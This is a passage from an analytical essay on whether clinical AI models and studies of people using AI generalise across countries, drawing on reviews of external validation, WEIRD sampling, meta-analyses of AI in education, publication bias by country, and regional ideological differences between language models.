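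In the 2024 study, models trained on some of the trials failed to predict which patients would recover in the trial left out of training. Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the trials differed too much from one another. If so, models would probably transfer poorly between countries, since even trials of similar drugs for the same disease differ too much.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. The 2024 models used up to 217 predictors but were trained on only 1,032 to 1,414 patients. With so many predictors and so few patients, a model is likely to learn chance patterns that do not recur in new patients.

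To test this, the team used data from 18 trials of two related drugs and kept only 33 predictors: 30 symptom scores, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. They drew the training and test patients at random from the pooled trials, so differences between trials could not explain a failure. They then added columns of random numbers to match the number of predictors in the 2024 study.

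They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of recoveries and the share of non-recoveries that a model predicts correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the random numbers lowered it from 0.61 to 0.53 for one type of model and from 0.58 to 0.54 for another. The results of the 2024 study were within the range of the models with random numbers. Excess predictors are therefore enough to cause such a failure, although differences between trials may have contributed.

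With 33 predictors and more patients, a combined model reached 0.63 on patients from the same pool of trials and 0.68 on three trials not used in its training. When the researchers left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 gave results within the range expected by chance. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports a similar result for two other groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Models trained on one group predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.66, about as well as in their own group.

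These scores are too low for a doctor to rely on safely when choosing a drug, but they affect how to interpret a loss of accuracy abroad. A model that has learned chance patterns will do worse on any new patients, including those in the next ward. To attribute a loss to the change of country, researchers need to know how much accuracy the model also loses on new patients at home. The COVID-19 study allows this comparison because it included later patients from Oxford and three other British hospital groups.

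### How often developers test models elsewhere

Most developers never find out whether their models would lose accuracy. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease and recorded how each team had tested its model:

| Test | Studies |
|---|---|
| No clearly independent test data | 136 |
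| Patients set aside from the same group | 12 |
| Patients from another place or institution | 17 |
| A separate, independent group of patients | 4 |

Only 21 studies (12%) included any external validation, and some of those studies may have used another hospital in the same country. None tested a model on patients from a later period at the same site.

In the studies that ran an external test, accuracy losses were mostly moderate. One model, which predicts loss of kidney function from chest X-rays, fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on a measure similar to the AUC. Another fell from an AUC of 0.93 to 0.85. Near-perfect scores came mainly from studies that detected existing disease in public datasets, and Suleiman and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to more varied patients.

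The reviews of cancer classifiers and kidney failure found similar gaps. Krones and Walker (2024), in *From theoretical models to practical deployment*, cite an estimate that 72% of recent clinical machine learning studies did not test their models at more than one site. El Arab and colleagues give a figure of about 16% for the care of mothers and babies, but it is hard to interpret because they describe it in one passage as the share of algorithms with external validation or regulatory approval, and in another as the share of reviews that report independent testing.

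When researchers do test clinical AI on outside data, some loss of accuracy is common. Wongveerasin and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 70 of 86 algorithms (81%) did worse on outside data than on their own. The 81% includes algorithms with even tiny losses, and the 86 may not be typical, since developers who expect a failure have little reason to publish a test.

International teams ran several of the tests described here. The COVID-19 paper has authors from Oxford and both Vietnamese hospitals, and the ultrasound paper has authors from all five African countries that supplied scans. The co-authors' institutions gave the teams access to patients whom the original developers could not have reached. The Bangkok researchers needed no such partnership because the training X-rays were public and the test patients were at their own hospital.

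## Whether findings about people and AI differ by region

Many applied AI studies measure people instead of models. For example, they test whether students learn more with a chatbot or whether users understand why a system produced its output. The third premise of the concentration argument is that such results vary between regions, and the fourth is that researchers generalise without checking. For studies of people, the evidence for the fourth premise is stronger.

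### Broad conclusions from Western samples

Explainable AI systems give reasons for their outputs, and researchers often test them by asking people whether the reasons are helpful. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) examined 206 such studies published between 2012 and 2022. Only 107 stated the participants' country or region, and in 87 of these (81.3%) all participants were from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations.

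Peters and Carman then checked whether each paper limited its conclusions to the people it had studied or made claims about users in general:

| Participants | Limited conclusions | Broad conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 75 |

Of the 75 papers with broad conclusions, 63 (84%) had only WEIRD participants, compared with 75% of papers with limited conclusions. A gap of that size could easily be chance, so the papers with broad conclusions had samples about as narrow as the rest. Five of the nine papers with only non-WEIRD participants also made broad claims, so the habit is not only Western.

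The classification depends on wording. One unqualified sentence, such as "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should", put a paper in the broad group. Peters and Carman suggest writing "our participants" and using the past tense instead, which would move many papers into the other group without changing their data.

Peters and Carman, like Henrich and colleagues, accept that researchers can have good reasons to generalise from WEIRD participants. But 193 of the 206 papers did not mention that culture might matter, so most gave readers no such reasons. Of 34 reviews of these user studies, 32 did not comment on the WEIRD samples and 28 made broad claims of their own.

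These counts support the fourth premise but do not show that any of the broad claims are false. Peters and Carman doubt those claims because of several psychology experiments in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China referred more to social roles and circumstances. Most explainable AI systems give the first kind of explanation. For example, a tutoring program might tell students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level, when some would prefer to read that the exercise suited most students at that level.

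None of the 206 papers tested whether people respond differently to the two kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether the cultural difference extends to AI. Peters and Carman also included only papers in English, so they may have missed relevant work from China and elsewhere.

### AI teaching in China and elsewhere

Research on AI in education has the opposite imbalance, toward Asia. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 133 experiments with language models, of which 104 took place in Asia, 14 in Europe and seven in North America. Of the 22 publications in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026), seven came from Taiwan, four from China and one from the United States. A school in Ohio therefore has more reason than one in Taipei to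 check whether the results apply to its students.

Huang and colleagues recorded each study's region but did not test whether it changed the results. Two other meta-analyses list region among the factors that affect results: *Investigating the effect of artificial intelligence in education (AIEd) on learning achievement* (2025), which covers 85 studies, and *Effect of Generative AI on Undergraduates' Learning Outcomes*, which covers 57.

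The most detailed regional comparison is *The effectiveness of GAI-assisted teaching methods in medical education* (Ma, Liu and Sun, 2026), which combines 78 controlled studies comparing medical, nursing or dental students taught with AI to those taught without it. Each effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation. With an effect of 1, the average student taught with AI would score higher than about 84% of those taught without it.

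| Region | Knowledge tests: studies | Effect (95% interval) | Practical tests: studies | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 1.23 (0.98 to 1.47) | 35 | 1.88 (1.57 to 2.19) |
| Rest of Asia | 9 | 0.30 (−0.34 to 0.93) | 11 | 0.45 (−0.19 to 1.12) |
| Europe and the Americas | 7 | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.60) | 4 | 0.91 (0.05 to 1.77) |

On knowledge tests, the interval for China does not overlap with the interval for the rest of Asia or the one for Europe and the Americas. On practical tests, it overlaps slightly with the interval for Europe and the Americas, where there were only four studies. The intervals for the rest of Asia and for Europe and the Americas overlap heavily on both tests.

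The divide is therefore between China and everywhere else, not between East and West. Ma and colleagues write that students "in the Asian region" gained knowledge, but the confidence interval for the rest of Asia, which includes India, Turkey, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, contains zero. The p-value of 0.023 they give for that group can't be right, because the interval implies one of about 0.35.

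Chinese studies also differed greatly from one another. The width of the interval for knowledge tests suggests that their true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.8, not much less than the gap of 1.06 that separates China from Europe and the Americas. Knowing only that a study is Chinese is therefore not enough to predict its result with much confidence.

### What might explain the gap

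The length of the teaching may explain a small part of the gap between regions. Four of the seven knowledge studies in Europe and the Americas covered a single lesson, compared with five of the 41 in China. Across all regions, single lessons had an average effect of 0.71 and the longest courses 1.26. Even if every study longer than one lesson had an effect of 1.26, length would explain only about 0.25 of the gap of 1.06.

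The teaching also differed. Although the review is about generative AI, some of the Chinese studies used software that reads medical scans, and one used IBM's Watson for Oncology. Courses on medical imaging, almost all of them in China, had the largest average effect on knowledge (1.74).

In several Chinese studies, the AI group also had a different kind of lesson. In one, the AI group had a flipped classroom, in which students prepare the material before class, while the other group had ordinary lectures. If the AI group did better, the flipped classroom could have been the reason. Another Chinese study used a flipped classroom for both groups, which isolates the effect of AI much better.

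Test design can also matter. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 11 results from programming education and found an average effect of only 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. In some of those studies students could use AI during the test, while in others they could use it only while learning. A high score earned using AI may be a poor measure of what a student has learned.

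Control groups can also differ between countries. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. If this is more common in one country than in another, the measured benefit there will be smaller even if the tool helps students equally in both.

Results can vary greatly with features like these, even within a single review. Huang and colleagues found an average effect on knowledge and skills of 0.90 when the language model acted as a tutor and 0.44 when it was only a tool for finding information or help. The effect was 1.02 in courses longer than eight weeks and 0.39 in those of one to four weeks. Experiments shorter than a week had an effect of 0.62, so the benefit did not rise steadily with time.

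To find out whether region itself modifies the effect, researchers would have to compare studies with similar lessons, tools and tests. Ma and colleagues looked at region, course, tool and duration one at a time, so their results cannot show how much of the Chinese advantage would remain after adjusting for the other three factors.

### Regional averages that depend on a few studies

Large differences between regions can mean little when the regional groups contain few studies. Tlili (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) help in computer science education?*, reviewed 28 studies and reported that students' region changes the effect of AI. The table gives simple averages and medians of the individual studies' effects.

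| Region | Studies | Average effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 14 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Europe | 11 | 1.74 | 0.68 |
| North America | 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Africa | 1 | 5.59 | 5.59 |

Europe has a higher average effect than Asia but a lower median. Its average is higher because of a single study of 94 students with an effect of 9.32, which is implausibly large for any kind of teaching. Without that study, the European average falls to 0.98. The African figure comes entirely from one study of 68 students.

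The outlying study was also from Turkey, which Tlili grouped with Europe, while Ma and colleagues grouped it with the rest of Asia. If Tlili had counted the study as Asian, the averages would have been 1.69 for Asia and 0.98 for Europe.

The effects of therapy chatbots vary much less by region. According to *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.42 standard deviations in American studies (interval 0.18 to 0.65) and by 0.37 in Chinese ones (0.17 to 0.57). The intervals overlap almost completely, and the differences between all the countries compared were not statistically significant (p = 0.199). But each country had few studies, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

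Samples in this field are also less Western than those in explainable AI. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* combined 14 randomised trials, which made 19 comparisons between a chatbot and a control group. Eleven of those comparisons had non-WEIRD participants.

Lund, Teel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Education Research Drives International and Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, examined 599 articles in educational technology and found that those on AI were more likely to have authors in several countries. But they point out that few researchers have tested whether teaching tools from one region work well in others.

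### The same experiments in many countries

Running the same experiment in many places is a cleaner test of regional differences than a meta-analysis, which compares studies that different teams designed in different ways. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each sample took part in about half of the experiments, and outside experts had reviewed the methods in advance.

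Only 15 of the 28 findings replicated, meaning that the effect was statistically significant and in the original direction. The median effect was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. For 11 of the 28, results varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but the variation was usually slight. Klein and colleagues found little difference between more and less WEIRD samples, and concluded that the size of an effect depended more on which effect they studied than on who took part.

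This is the best evidence against the third premise, but it is weaker than it looks because almost half of the findings failed to replicate, and an effect that is zero everywhere cannot vary between countries. Of the 11 findings that did vary, most were among those with the largest effects, and only one had an average effect near zero. Real effects may therefore vary more than the overall result suggests.

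The team also preferred short tasks that people could complete in a web browser, which made it practical to run them in so many places. Such tasks leave little room for local conditions to affect the result. A semester-long course with an AI tutor would leave more, because it depends on the curriculum, teachers and exams, all of which differ between countries.

In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity in the replication of psychological effects*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) examined the cultural comparison in *Many Labs 2*. They found that its samples were not very culturally varied and that it had little statistical power to detect cultural differences. When they reanalyzed the data using other measures of culture, the differences were slightly larger, but the conclusion did not change substantially. *Many Labs 2* therefore shows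 that large regional differences are not typical of simple experiments, but it does not rule out differences in how people learn from AI or trust it.

### When the researchers' country affects the result

Klein and colleagues published the results of all 28 experiments, whether or not they replicated, which researchers and journals do not usually do. If the pressure to publish positive results differs between countries, published effects will differ even when people in those countries respond the same way.

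The classic evidence is from medicine. Vickers, Goyal and colleagues examined the abstracts of controlled trials in *Do certain countries produce only positive results?* (1998). Every acupuncture trial from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan favoured acupuncture. Among trials of other treatments, the new treatment did better than the control in 75% of those published in England, 89% in Japan, 95% in Taiwan, 97% in Russia or the Soviet Union and 99% in China.

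Some treatments could work better in certain countries, but it is implausible that almost all of them do. Vickers and colleagues thought publication bias was a likely explanation, meaning that trials with disappointing results were not published. Their data are almost three decades old, and research practices in China have changed considerably since then.

The same kind of bias could still have enlarged the Chinese effects in medical teaching. Of the 78 studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 51 came from mainland China and 38 were in Chinese. If all 38 came from the mainland, they made up about three-quarters of the studies from there. For both knowledge and practical scores, small studies tended to report different effects from large ones, which is a common sign of publication bias.

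Using trim-and-fill, a standard method, Ma and colleagues estimated that no studies were missing and concluded that their results were robust. But the method is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. It also relies on gaps in the pattern of results, so it may miss a bias that raises nearly every result in a country. Their review does not compare Chinese studies published in English with those published in Chinese, which would be a useful further check.

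Research from the United States may have its own bias. Fanelli and Ioannidis (2013), in *US studies may overestimate effect sizes in softer research*, examined 1,174 results from 82 meta-analyses in genetics and psychiatry. In studies that measured behaviour, researchers in the United States were more likely than others to report extreme effects in the direction they had predicted. This pattern did not appear in studies that measured only biological outcomes.

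Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data with standard methods and found no evidence that American studies overestimated effects. Fanelli and Ioannidis replied that the reanalysis supported them. *Meta-assessment of bias in science* (Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis, 2017) examined about 3,000 meta-analyses from all disciplines. It partly confirmed that American studies overestimated effects, but the overestimation was smaller than before and varied between fields. Small studies were a more consistent source of exaggerated effects.

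The 2017 study also found that researchers in long-distance collaborations were more likely to overestimate effects. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that an international author list protects against bias.

In this case, the authors' affiliations, and not only what they study, provide information about the findings. This information is weak because it concerns averages over many studies. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, is a better guide to whether a particular study is likely to be biased. Independent teams in two countries could also run the same preregistered study in both, which would help separate differences between participants from differences between researchers.

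### Models with different values

In studies of people and AI, the AI system may vary by region. Huang and colleagues found that 87% of their studies used ChatGPT, but many Chinese studies in Ma and colleagues' review used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. If the models behave differently, a comparison between countries is partly a comparison between models.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested whether models from different regions make different political judgements. They asked models from several countries to describe prominent and controversial people from recent world history, and then to rate how favourable their own descriptions were. Asking for a description first made it less obvious that the test was about political opinions. Western and non-Western models judged major figures in geopolitical conflicts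 differently.

American models also differed from one another, for example on inclusion and social inequality, so a model's country is only a rough guide to its answers. Another weakness of the ratings is that models judging their own text may apply different standards.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The agency chose the narratives and has an interest in showing that American models are better, so the test provides little evidence of whether the American models are politically biased.

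*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers about moral and social values with international survey results. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told to answer as a person from a particular country, the newer models gave answers closer to that country's survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

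All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may give different answers. The results still complicate any study of how people respond to AI advice. Suppose researchers find that a chatbot changes more people's minds about a moral question in China than in Germany. If the Chinese participants used a Chinese model, the difference could come from the model's arguments rather than the participants. Using one model in both countries would not fully solve the problem, because Buyl and colleagues found that the same model gave different judgements in Chinese and English. Researchers would also need to compare what the chatbot told each group.
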